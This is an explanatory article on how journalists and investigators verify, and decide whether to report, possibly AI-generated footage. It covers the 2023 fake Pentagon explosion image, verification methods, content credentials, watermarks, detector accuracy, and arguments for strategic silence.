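# Reporting on Unverified Synthetic Media Without Amplifying It

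## What makes a possibly fake clip hard to report?

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. They often surface in the first hours of a breaking story, when a journalist, an investigator or an AI assistant may have to respond to a clip before anyone can show where it came from. Repeating the clip may spread a fabrication, but ignoring it or calling it fake may bury evidence of a real event. An early and unusually well-documented example is a picture of an explosion that never happened.

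### The Pentagon image of May 2023

On the morning of May 22, 2023, Twitter (now X) users shared a picture of black smoke beside a large building. They captioned it as an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense in Arlington, Virginia, but no explosion had occurred.

The picture's origin is still unclear. In *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, Saliba (2023) reported for ABC News on a post from about 8:42 a.m. by an account that presented itself as a news organisation, but could not confirm that this was the original. *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the picture first appeared on Facebook. Menn's later Washington Post investigation, *Viral Pentagon explosion hoax took off from pro-Russian accounts*, found that the earliest confirmed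 Twitter post came from an account that mixed conspiracy theories with praise for Vladimir Putin.

The Day's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*, which is also Washington Post reporting, has the best timeline of how the claim spread. At 10:06 an account named "Walter Bloomberg", with more than 650,000 followers and no known tie to the Bloomberg news company, posted a single line about a large explosion, without a picture, and called it an initial report. Other market-news accounts repeated the line within minutes. At 10:11 an account called Bloomberg Feed, also unrelated to the company, posted the same claim with the image. The account had a blue check mark, which Twitter by then sold to anyone for a monthly fee.

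Larger outlets then spread the claim, though no credible American outlet had reported an explosion. The Russian state network RT passed it to more than three million followers, Marcelo (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*. In India, Republic TV showed the image on air and cited RT as its source. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found that News18 MP, First India News, Times Now Navbharat and Zee News had also run the claim as news.

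The refutation was quick by most standards. Nate Hiner, a captain who handled communications for the Arlington fire department, got a first call at 10:10. Hiner spent about five minutes looking for an alert from the dispatch software, a matching incident on the list of active 911 calls, and eyewitness posts on Twitter, and found none of them. Agreeing on a public statement with the Defense Department and the Pentagon's police took longer. A Pentagon spokesperson's denial was circulating by 10:24, and the fire department posted its own at 10:27, which was 21 minutes after the "Walter Bloomberg" post but an hour and three quarters after the earliest post that ABC News found. By early afternoon the "Walter Bloomberg" post had more than 730,000 views, while the official denial had 78,000 by four o'clock, according to The Day.

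The episode became famous because share prices moved. According to CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023), the Dow Jones index fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had fully recovered by 10:13. This timing is hard to square with press accounts that credited the picture with the fall and the debunking with the rebound. The index hit bottom before Bloomberg Feed posted the image, and it recovered eleven minutes before the Pentagon's denial circulated. Smaller accounts had been sharing the picture earlier, so it may have played some part, and private doubts may have spread before the official ones. Still, a line of text from a familiar-looking account probably caused much of the reaction. Renee DiResta, then research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that anyone with Photoshop experience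 could have produced the image, and probably a better one.

### Some terms

The Pentagon picture was synthetic but not a deepfake. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The fake clips of the American late-night hosts Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart that NPR covered in August 2026 are typical, and *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (Veltman, 2026) describes how they spread. People often use "deepfake" for any AI fake, but the distinction is useful because the person shown in a deepfake can come forward and deny it, while footage of an unnamed street or harbour often has nobody who can.

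Miscaptioned media are genuine footage with a false time, place or description attached. In 2020 Donald Trump retweeted an authentic video of a Black man pushing a white woman into a New York subway train, captioned "Black Lives Matter / Antifa". Brookings' *How hate and misinformation go viral* notes that the video was more than a year old and that the man, who was mentally ill, had no known ties to either movement.

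An unverified clip has not yet been shown to be real or fake. The word describes the evidence and doesn't imply that the clip is either one. The Pentagon image was unverified to someone scrolling at 10:12 that Monday. A quarter of an hour later it had been shown to be fake, although the file had not changed. People often hear "unverified" as a polite way of saying "probably fake", which causes a good deal of trouble.

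Amplification is any act that brings content to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Republic TV's broadcast counts, and so does criticism. *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Kertscher, 2023), describes a Facebook video from the day after the hoax. With the fake tweet in the background, the narrator cried out that the Pentagon was under attack, then less than a minute later admitted to joking and referred viewers to the Post's story about the hoax. Viewers who left before then saw the false claim without the correction.

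### Three questions about one clip

"Is it real?" runs together at least three questions:

1. The file: did AI make it or substantially alter it?
2. The caption: does the footage show the thing, the place and the time that the caption claims?
3. The event: did the thing described actually happen?

AI almost certainly made the Pentagon image, the caption was false, and there was no explosion. That makes it a slightly misleading example to learn from, because a clip is often false in some of these ways but not others.

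The subway video is a real recording of an assault, but the caption attributing it to Black Lives Matter or Antifa is false. Software that correctly found no sign of AI would not have corrected that claim.

A fake clip can also depict a real event. In September 2026, fact-checkers across Europe dealt with AI-made videos of real floods in Nepal and Tibet. In *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which pools the work of fact-checking organisations, lists these videos among the month's most widely circulated false stories. A reader who learned only that "the flood video is fake" could easily conclude that there had been no flood.

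Whether AI altered a clip is a separate question from whether the post misleads viewers. Suppose a witness films a fire in poor light and runs the video through an AI tool that brightens it and redraws some of the detail. AI has altered the file, perhaps substantially, but the fire is real and the caption is accurate. Or suppose someone films an emergency drill at a refinery and posts it with the right place and date and the words "flames at the refinery this morning". The file is authentic and the caption is literally true, but there was no accident.

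Answering one question therefore may not answer the next. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and their misuse, makes this point about technical records of a file's origin, which can establish how someone produced a file without establishing that the depicted event occurred. In Hiner's case, the fire department's dispatch records settled whether the event had occurred, and after that it hardly mattered what software had drawn the smoke. Proof that AI had drawn it would have been much less useful, since someone can make a fake picture of a real explosion.

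### What had changed by late 2026

The Pentagon image was crude. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the grass and concrete faded into each other, the fence was irregular, and a strange black pole was part of both the pavement and the fence. By July 2026, Farid was saying that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had built to spot them, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

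Wu and colleagues go through what the generators on sale by October 2026 could do, going by the developers' own documentation. Several of these features bear directly on news footage:

- Users can correct one region of a picture by conversation and leave the rest alone. That is enough to repair a fence that melts into a crowd barrier.
- Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps up to five characters consistent from one picture to the next. Several fabricated views of one scene can then pass for independent witnesses.
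- Some generators search the web for real landmarks, weather or logos while composing a picture. A correct street sign in the background is weaker evidence than it used to be.

It is much harder to say how common such material is. The best regular count comes from EDMO's network. In September 2026, 235 of its 1,525 fact-checks in the European Union and Norway, or 15%, concerned content made or manipulated with AI. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) gives the same share for June, 210 of 1,361. That was four points higher than in May, an increase EDMO attributed largely to a craze for AI-made World Cup fan videos. In December 2025 the count was 252 of 1,605, just under 16%, which EDMO (2026) called a record at the time.

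The share fluctuated over those nine months without rising much, and roughly 85% of what the fact-checkers took on in September did not involve AI. But these figures cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine, so they are not a guide to what people see. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. That figure is far higher, but "fake" is also a much vaguer category. Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting cannot measure how often people misuse the current generators, which seems right.

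Disasters and wars attract both AI-generated videos and old footage with new captions. *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) describes AI-generated videos circulating alongside recycled ones after disasters in Venezuela and China, and spreading faster than reliable information. Anyone who checks only for AI will mistake a lot of old footage for new.

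### A burning port, and four ways it can go

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. During an armed conflict, an anonymous account posts a 20-second video of a port on fire and writes in the caption that the port has just come under attack. Searches turn up no earlier copy online.

Finding no earlier copy of a clip is evidence against the simplest kind of miscaptioning, in which someone reposts a well-known old clip. But it doesn't distinguish a witness's fresh recording from a video generated ten minutes ago or an old recording that its owner never uploaded. Reporters also lack the official confirmation that was available in Arlington, where Hiner could check a complete list of emergencies within minutes and had no reason to lie about it. A port authority in a war may be unreachable or under orders to deny everything.

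Someone with this clip can pass it on or withhold it. In the table, "real" means genuine footage of the event the caption describes, and "fake" means synthetic or miscaptioned footage.

| | The clip is real | The clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it on | The public learns of the attack. Harm can still fall on people recognisable in the footage and their families, and on port workers if the footage helps the attacker aim again. | Viewers believe in an attack that did not happen, or not there and then. Harm falls on them, on relatives of people at the port, on whoever wrongly gets the blame, and on the credibility of whoever shared the clip. |
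| Withhold it | People nearby miss a warning, and the victims lose evidence of what happened to them. The person who took a risk to film it did so for nothing. | The fake gains no new audience here. People who have already met it elsewhere are left without a correction. |

Declaring a real clip fake is worse than withholding it, because it gives whoever attacked the port a ready-made denial, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. In February 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS News reports that President Trump suggested the missile might have been another country's, and that Iran released video as evidence that it was American. A government at war has a strong motive to fabricate such a video, but if the video is genuine, it is evidence of who carried out the strike.

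A little arithmetic shows why two careful people can look at the same port video and decide differently. Let *p* be the probability that the clip is fake, *F* the harm from passing on a fake, and *R* the harm from withholding a real clip. Leaving aside the smaller harms in the other two cells, passing it on does less expected harm when

*pF* < (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* < *R* / (*F* + *R*).

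If spreading a fake would do four times as much harm as withholding a real clip, the chance that the clip is fake has to be below one in five to justify publishing it. If the two harms are equal, the chance has to be below one half. A newsroom can therefore accept a higher chance of a fake for a video that could send people out of the path of a chemical fire than for one that only adds detail to a known attack.

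A possibly fake clip is hard to report because nobody can determine *p* just by watching it, and because the harms fall on different people. An outlet that airs a fake hears about it the same day from rivals and its own audience. Hardly anyone complains about a real clip that never ran, because hardly anyone knows about it. A newsroom that counts only the damage it can see will set *R* close to zero and hold back too much, while an account that depends on clicks will set *F* close to zero.

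The decision also depends on how long checking takes. Withholding the port video for an hour is a much smaller step than withholding it permanently, and an hour of checking may move *p* much closer to zero or one. But for people downwind of the port, the warning becomes less useful with every minute of checking.

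## How do journalists and investigators check whether footage is real?

Journalists and investigators check a clip by gathering evidence that raises or lowers the probability that it is fake. Most of that evidence comes from outside the file, such as who posted it, what the place looks like, and what other cameras recorded. Those who use publicly available material call this open-source investigation, or OSINT. They tend to leave AI-detection software until late in the process, because its output is hard to interpret without the other findings.

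### Saving the clip and tracing it

An investigator who finds the port video saves it first, because the uploader or the platform may remove it. The best-known standard is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020 for investigators whose material may end up in court. It calls for keeping the web address, the page's source code, a dated capture of the whole page, the media file with any metadata, the surrounding comments and account details, and a note of who collected the material and how. Investigators also compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash years later proves that nobody has changed the saved copy since the day it was collected, but not that the file was unaltered before then.

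Under the Protocol, investigators should also work with several hypotheses instead of favouring one. The port video has at least five possible explanations: an attack, an accidental fire, a drill, an older fire, and a scene that AI made or altered. Each later check rules out some of these.

Investigators next look for the earliest copy. Advanced search on social media platforms can help identify who first posted a video and whether that account has a history of dubious posts, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2026). The upload time sets the latest possible date for the footage, so a video posted at 6:40 cannot show a fire that broke out at 7:00, but the footage could be much older than the post. The oldest public copy may not be the original, since videos often circulate in private message groups first.

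If the uploader can be reached safely, the reporter asks who filmed the video, from where, and what happened just before and after. The most useful requests are for things a forger would struggle to supply, such as the untrimmed recording or a photo from the same window an hour later. The original file may also hold the time, location and device data that platforms usually strip out, though anyone can edit ordinary metadata. Willingness to help doesn't settle whether the footage is real, because a frightened witness may refuse to answer and a liar may cooperate. A newer difficulty is that a reporter often has no reliable way to tell whether the person on a video call is human, according to *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Princeton and New York University workshop for journalists and technologists.

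The reporter also runs still frames through a reverse image search to look for older versions. A match from before the alleged attack shows that the caption is false, and is about the strongest evidence this work can produce. The port video has no match, so the search doesn't settle whether it is real. NYU Libraries advises that a failed search is not proof of AI but "can be a red flag", and even that may be too strong for breaking news.

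### Where and when

An investigator geolocates the port video by comparing its cranes, storage tanks, breakwater and skyline with maps and satellite images, and working out where the camera must have stood. If the tanks are in the wrong place, the caption names the wrong port. If everything fits, the video shows the port in the caption, but the fire may still have been added.

Investigators have long assumed that footage they can locate is more likely to be real. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by three staff members at the human rights organisation WITNESS, explains why this assumption is weakening. Someone can use AI to add flames to a genuine video of a port, and the background will pass every geolocation test because it is real. Inventing a whole location is harder. The article, which draws on tests from October 2025,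 judged that video models generally could not yet do it well enough to survive rigorous checking, but that judgement is now a year old. A forger can also start from a single real frame. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame of real crisis footage and had them generate what came next.

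Footage that matches a real place and event may still have been altered. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated what looked like security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Fact-checkers matched the buildings, compared the clip with other verified footage and declared it genuine, and one investigator found the exact coordinates of two strikes. Experts in AI detection then noticed blurring around parts of the frame, and motorcycles and pedestrians that reacted oddly to the blast, and thought someone might have manipulated the video with AI. Nobody disputes that the strikes happened, but whether the video is authentic remains unresolved.

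Shadows can help establish when footage was filmed. The tangent of the sun's elevation equals an object's height divided by the length of its shadow, so if a 30-metre crane casts a 30-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The shadow's direction gives the sun's compass bearing. If the location is known, elevation and bearing together fix the time of day and narrow the date to two days of the year, one on each side of a solstice. Measurements from a shaky video are less precise, so they give two ranges of dates instead. Shadows cannot show the year, and they are no help at night or under cloud.

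Weather records are mainly useful for showing that a caption is wrong. If smoke in a video drifts east, but the weather station at the port named in the caption recorded a strong easterly wind, which would push the smoke west, something is wrong with the caption. A match is much weaker evidence, because the wind blows the same way on many days.

The condition of buildings can help date a scene too. The WITNESS team edited a picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, to show it intact, with a security-camera timestamp of October 15, 2025. Fire had destroyed the real building that July, so a reporter who knew Kut would have rejected the picture. Google's Gemini assistant accepted the timestamp until the testers asked about the building's current state.

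### Other cameras and satellites

A large fire at a working port normally has many witnesses. If a second person filmed it from a ferry, the flames and smoke should match the first video at the same moment from a different angle. Investigators line up such clips frame by frame and by their sound. They can also use sound to check the camera's distance. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a camera one kilometre from an explosion records the bang roughly three seconds after the flash. If the flash and bang coincide in a clip supposedly shot from that far away, that suggests someone at least edited the soundtrack.

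Two clips corroborate each other only if they come from separate sources. Fifty reposts of one clip still count as one source, and current generators can produce several consistent views of a scene that never existed, so investigators need to check each uploader. A lack of other footage is a reason to doubt a video of a busy harbour at noon, but a much weaker one during an internet shutdown.

Investigators can combine videos and satellite images to establish facts that no single clip could show. In Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne, who co-founded the newspaper's visual investigations team, gives the example of a strike in Iran. Videos appeared online within about 30 minutes of each other. By working out where people had filmed them, Browne could confirm that the same initial wave of attacks had hit a school and the military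 facility beside it. Satellite images then indicated that the strikes were highly precise, probably with guided munitions.

Satellite pictures from before and after the alleged attack could confirm a fire at the port by showing burnt tanks. They would date the fire only to the interval between two satellite passes, and a burnt tank looks much the same after an accident as after an attack. They also wouldn't authenticate the video, since someone can fabricate footage of a real fire.

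Even experienced teams can draw the wrong conclusions from footage. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, investigators at major newsrooms and independent organisations analysed the available videos, and some reached contradictory conclusions. The videos were real, but they did not show who had caused the explosion. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, a feature from September 2026, describes the amendments and editors' notes that followed.

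### Content credentials

Some cameras and editing programs now attach a signed record, called a content credential, to each file. The main standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The camera records details such as the device and time, computes a hash of the picture, and signs both with a cryptographic key. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entries. If someone changes the picture without adding an entry, it no longer matches the signed hash and the check fails.

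A valid credential is good evidence that a particular device produced the file and that the listed edits are the only ones since. But a camera pointed at a screen will sign a picture of the screen, and it will sign footage of a fire drill just as it would footage of a real fire. Schellmann and colleagues describe a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Proving that the photograph is authentic does not prove that the missile was Iranian, and Times reporters had to consult weapons experts to determine its origin.

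A missing credential proves nothing, because a genuine photograph can lose one, or never have one, for several ordinary reasons:

- Most of the phones and cameras now in use were made without the feature.
- Social media platforms regularly strip metadata from what users upload.
- Newsroom software does the same. At one organisation that Schellmann and colleagues describe, the program that imported photos deleted the credentials until the supplier fixed it, and the publishing system still removes them before readers see the pictures.
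- Some photographers in hostile places carry cameras without the feature on purpose, as Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, explain, because the record could help a government track them.

Manufacturers have given the credential opposite meanings. Google's Pixel 10 attaches one to every photo from its camera app, according to Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025). In *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), PetaPixel criticized Samsung's Galaxy S25 for adding one only when the user had edited the photo with AI, so ordinary photos had none.

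Adoption is growing but patchy. Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* lists the Pixel 10 and a professional Sony video camera as examples of progress in 2025. TikTok joined the standard's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), and by October Apple was also engaging with content authenticity efforts, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026). These developments don't show how many news photographs reach readers with their credentials intact, but the newsroom that had trouble with its publishing system suggests that few do.

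### Watermarks

A credential is stored as metadata in the file, whereas a watermark is part of the picture itself. The most widely used watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. A participating generator changes the pixels of an image or video, or the frequencies of a sound recording, in a pattern that people cannot perceive but software designed for it can detect. The pattern can survive taking a screenshot or resaving the file, either of which would delete metadata.

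Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on October 6, 2026. It recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The website carries a warning that it is not a general AI detector. Apple's models should be added "soon", according to Romero (2026) in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. Google's total of watermarked images and videos had passed 100 billion by May 2026, and *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) puts it at 180 billion in October.

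A detected watermark is strong evidence that AI had some part in making the file, since Google says false detections are very rare. But the watermark can come from editing as well as generation. A witness who brightens a genuine video of the port with one of these AI tools may leave the same watermark as someone who invents the whole fire. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph could also run it through such a tool, then present the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

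Failing to find a watermark is only weak evidence that footage is real. The forger may have used a model from a company that doesn't use the watermark, or heavy compression may have damaged it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, notes that some websites already claim to remove SynthID watermarks. According to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, OpenAI's checker accepts still images and audio but not video, so journalists have been uploading screenshots of videos.

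Two images of US senator Mitch McConnell show that proving a photograph is real can be harder than proving an image is fake. In early July 2026, a fake image of McConnell on life support went viral, and detection tools eventually found an invisible watermark in it. A few days later, McConnell's office released a real photograph. Schellmann and Kshirsagar write that some tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove it was genuine.

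### What a detector's alarm is worth

Developers train AI detectors on real and generated media to pick up statistical differences between the two, so the detectors don't need a deliberate mark in the file. A detector gives each new file a score and flags it as AI-made if the score is above some threshold.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. It is tempting to conclude that a flagged clip is 90% likely to be fake, or perhaps 95%. The true figure also depends on the base rate, which is the share of incoming clips that are fake to begin with. If that share is *b*, Bayes' rule gives

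P(fake | flagged) = 0.90*b* / (0.90*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)).

For 10,000 incoming clips, the results are:

| Share of clips that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Chance that a flagged clip is fake | Chance that an unflagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 9.5% |

When fakes are rare, most alarms are false because the software checks so many more real clips than fakes. A news agency that screens everything its own photographers send in is near the top row, while a fact-checking desk whose readers forward only suspicious clips may be near the bottom. The same alarm should therefore worry the fact-checking desk much more than the agency. If passing on a fake and withholding a real clip would do equal harm, the cut-off for publishing is a one-half probability that the clip is fake. The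 alarm is then enough to stop publication at the fact-checking desk but not at the agency.

Nobody has measured what share of anonymous videos of burning ports are fake. An investigator has to estimate the probability from the earlier checks, which is the main reason to do them first. If a known witness sent in a clip with the untrimmed original, it is unlikely to be fake, and may remain fairly unlikely even after a detector raises an alarm. A clip whose uploader has vanished is much more likely to be fake after the same alarm.

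This detector flags 90% of fake clips and 5% of real ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18. An alarm from a second detector with the same rates multiplies the odds by another 18 only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. They often won't be, because heavy compression can cause errors in both.

### How detectors do on current footage

A detector that catches 90% of fakes with a 5% false alarm rate would be very good, but most measured results on realistic video are far worse.

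Liu, Luan and colleagues ran the most relevant test in *Reality Perception Gap* (November 2026). They assembled 10,000 videos, including crime, disaster and war footage, of which about 70% were AI-made or AI-altered. They compressed each video between one and twenty times, using settings measured on real uploads to platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. When they allowed only 1% false alarms, none of the 18 research detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes.

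Two of those detectors fail in opposite ways, and a reporter can't interpret a detector's result without knowing which kind of error it tends to make. At its normal threshold, D3 caught 74% of fakes but also flagged 44% of real videos. If a tenth of incoming clips are fake, a flag from D3 raises the probability that a clip is fake from 10% to only 16%. WaveRep flagged just 0.5% of real videos, so its flag raises that probability to about 73%. But it caught only 12% of fakes, so a clean result lowers the probability only from 10% to 9%.

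Much of the difficulty in detecting fakes comes from reposting. Liu and colleagues compressed videos repeatedly and tracked how often the detection tool WaveRep ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. The rate fell from 93% to nearly 50%, which is no better than chance, within five rounds. Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in five other detector setups, built on AI models that analyse video. On average, these caught 46% of fakes before a simulation of social media sharing and 1.4% after it. This is a practical reason to look for the earliest copy, which has usually been compressed fewer times.

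Watching footage closely is not a reliable way to tell whether it is real. Liu and colleagues showed 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, who were right 55% of the time, no better than if they had called every clip fake. They mistook about one in three real clips for AI, and the specialists did no better than the students. In a study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 53% of the videos from commercial generators as AI-generated, and only 41% of those from one called Seedance 2.0.

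Both papers mainly tested research software, but newsrooms often buy commercial tools. These have done better in some tests, though the evidence is thinner. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 2024 social media deepfakes, on which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools caught simple fakes, and they did best with audio. They struggled with an AI-made picture of a seaside port, perhaps because developers trained some of them mostly on faces. Only a few could analyse video.

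The Times found that the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) seems to conflict with this. The audit, done for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs from the Iran war through five commercial detectors, which wrongly labelled them AI-made in 10 of 75 tests (13%). The choice of photographs may explain the difference. The head of ZeroGPT, one of the companies in the audit, told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can trigger false alarms, and that photographs from conflict zones often have several of these features.

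The five tools also varied widely. ScamAI flagged 6 of the 15 real photographs, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. But those two were also the worst at catching pictures that the auditors had altered with AI to change their meaning, and Sightengine caught only 5 of 15. AI or Not came closest to the imaginary 90-and-5 detector, catching all 15 altered pictures with one false alarm. It also flagged 87% of the pictures in which AI had only improved the lighting and blurred the background. Those flags may be technically correct, but they would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the event took place. Each group had only 15 pictures, so these scores could easily shift in a larger test.

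### What has changed for investigators

Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), which grew out of the same workshop as *Holding the Line*, sorts tools by purpose and advises newsrooms to stop treating them as classifiers of "real" and "fake". Authentication tools help establish where a file came from, and verification tools help establish whether it depicts what the caption claims. A newsroom uses different tools at different stages and builds confidence from their combined results. The guide's list of tools is a starting point, not an endorsement, because CITP has not tested every tool itself.

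Reporters at the workshop disliked detectors' percentage scores. They said that 70% confidence that an image is not AI-made does not help them, because they and their audiences want to know whether it is authentic, and because nobody can explain where the 70% came from. The second complaint is stronger. A yes-or-no answer would hide the uncertainty, but the 70% is usually not a probability that a newsroom can act on either, because the software doesn't account for the uploader, the location or how common AI-made images are. The tool's past error rate on compressed footage of the same kind would help reporters more.

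Browne expects video, and particularly audio, to become extremely hard to check. But the mistakes Browne sees newcomers make are older ones. They assume too much and don't have experienced colleagues check their work. Henk van Ess, an expert in open-source investigation, told Poynter that 60 to 70% of visual forensics is human work. The figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement, but the detector results support the general idea.

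Investigators also use AI for some of their searching. Early in the war in Gaza, Browne's team used a model to scan satellite images of areas that Israel had designated as safe for civilians. The model found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. False alarms did little harm because a reporter checked every result before publication to rule out old craters and water towers.

Showing how footage was checked has also become more important. The Times team sometimes publishes its steps alongside a story, which Browne says also brings in people with more information. The WITNESS article for the Reuters Institute recommends that investigators document each step and source so that others can repeat the work. A reader can repeat a geolocation with a free map, but has little way to check a score that commercial software gives without explanation.

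### When the experts cannot tell

Local reporters rarely have forensic specialists to call, so in March 2023 WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with media forensics experts. The experts run several tools on a suspicious file and interpret the results. In 36% of the cases WITNESS counted, even some of the most advanced tools failed to give a reliable result, for reasons such as heavy compression or a lack of suitable training data.

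The force reports such cases as inconclusive and explains why. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video that appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine. Its resolution was too low for the force's detection models to give a conclusive result. The analysts' copy of the Borhan Street video was a recording of a monitor playing security-camera footage, so the metadata was gone and the extra copying had blurred the traces that detectors use. Many detectors are also built for faces, so they are poorly suited to explosions and fires. The port video would probably have both problems.

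Experts sometimes overrule the software. In a court case against protesters in Georgia, a tool flagged a video as AI-generated because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area, which the experts recognised as ordinary editing. In another Georgian case, fact-checkers had a leaked phone call in which a senior clergyman seemed to withdraw support for the protests. They needed to know both whether AI had made the recording and whether the voice was his, because finding no trace of AI would not rule out a human impersonator.

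Wojciak and anlen say that showing footage is authentic is far harder than finding signs of manipulation. One clear watermark can expose a fake, but a real clip may need technical analysis, local knowledge and several kinds of corroboration, and still be rated only "probably genuine". They want analysts to give the evidence for every result and say how confident they are. For the port video, analysts might report that the location matches, that a satellite image shows a fire, and that they could not determine whether this particular recording is authentic.

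## When should a newsroom stay silent about a fake?

If the port video turns out to be fake, the newsroom has to decide whether to say so publicly. A correction will reach some people who believed the video, but it will also introduce the video to people who had never heard of it. Saying nothing for this reason is a form of strategic silence, which the Media Manipulation Casebook defines as "the use of editorial discretion for the public good".

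The modern argument for strategic silence dates mainly from 2018 and 2019, when American researchers were worried about coverage of white nationalists, trolls and hoaxes. Only part of their argument applies to AI-made war footage, which they were not considering.

### Two precedents

The best-known advocates of staying silent are Joan Donovan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher who founded Data & Society. *Stop the Presses?* (2019), their paper, draws on white violence and suicide, two subjects that American journalists have learned to handle with care.

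In the 1920s, Black newspapers played down news about the Ku Klux Klan, a policy known as "dignified silence". Jewish organisations later pressed editors to "quarantine" American Nazis. Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you’ll know who I am* describes both policies and what they were meant to prevent. When the New York World exposed the Klan in 1921, it printed an image of a secret membership application. According to the historian Felix Harcourt, thousands of readers tore it out and joined. Donovan and boyd write that in the 1960s the American Nazi Party recruited more members where local newspapers covered it than where Jewish groups had persuaded newspapers not to.

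These accounts are suggestive, but newspapers also tend to cover a movement more where it is already growing, which would produce the same pattern. *The Black Press and the Ku Klux Klan*, from the African American Intellectual History Society, describes a dispute in the 1920s over whether press attention was helping the Klan thrive. Withholding a group's recruiting material is also very different from withholding news of its violence. Journalists such as Ida B. Wells took great risks to publicise lynchings.

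Evidence on suicide reporting is much stronger. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news reports:

- After reports that a celebrity had died by suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 18%. This estimate comes from 14 studies, which typically followed the numbers for about four weeks.
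- When the reports gave the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.
- For reporting on suicide in general, the researchers found no clear association. Each extra article went with a rise of 0.2%, and the confidence interval included zero.

Studies like these can't prove that the reports caused the deaths, because people also hear about a celebrity's death from friends, and some may react to the death itself. Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, which would make the 13% too high. Three of the 14 studies concerned one actor, Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowers the estimate to 10%. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most of the research points to a causal link. This conclusion is a little stronger than before-and-after comparisons allow. Still, grief alone would not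 easily explain the larger rise in deaths by the reported method.

The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention drew on this research to make 14 recommendations to the media, such as leaving out the method, keeping the story out of the top spot and telling readers where to find help. They don't recommend ignoring the death. Stories about people who came through a crisis may prevent suicides, and a newsroom that never mentioned suicide would lose that benefit.

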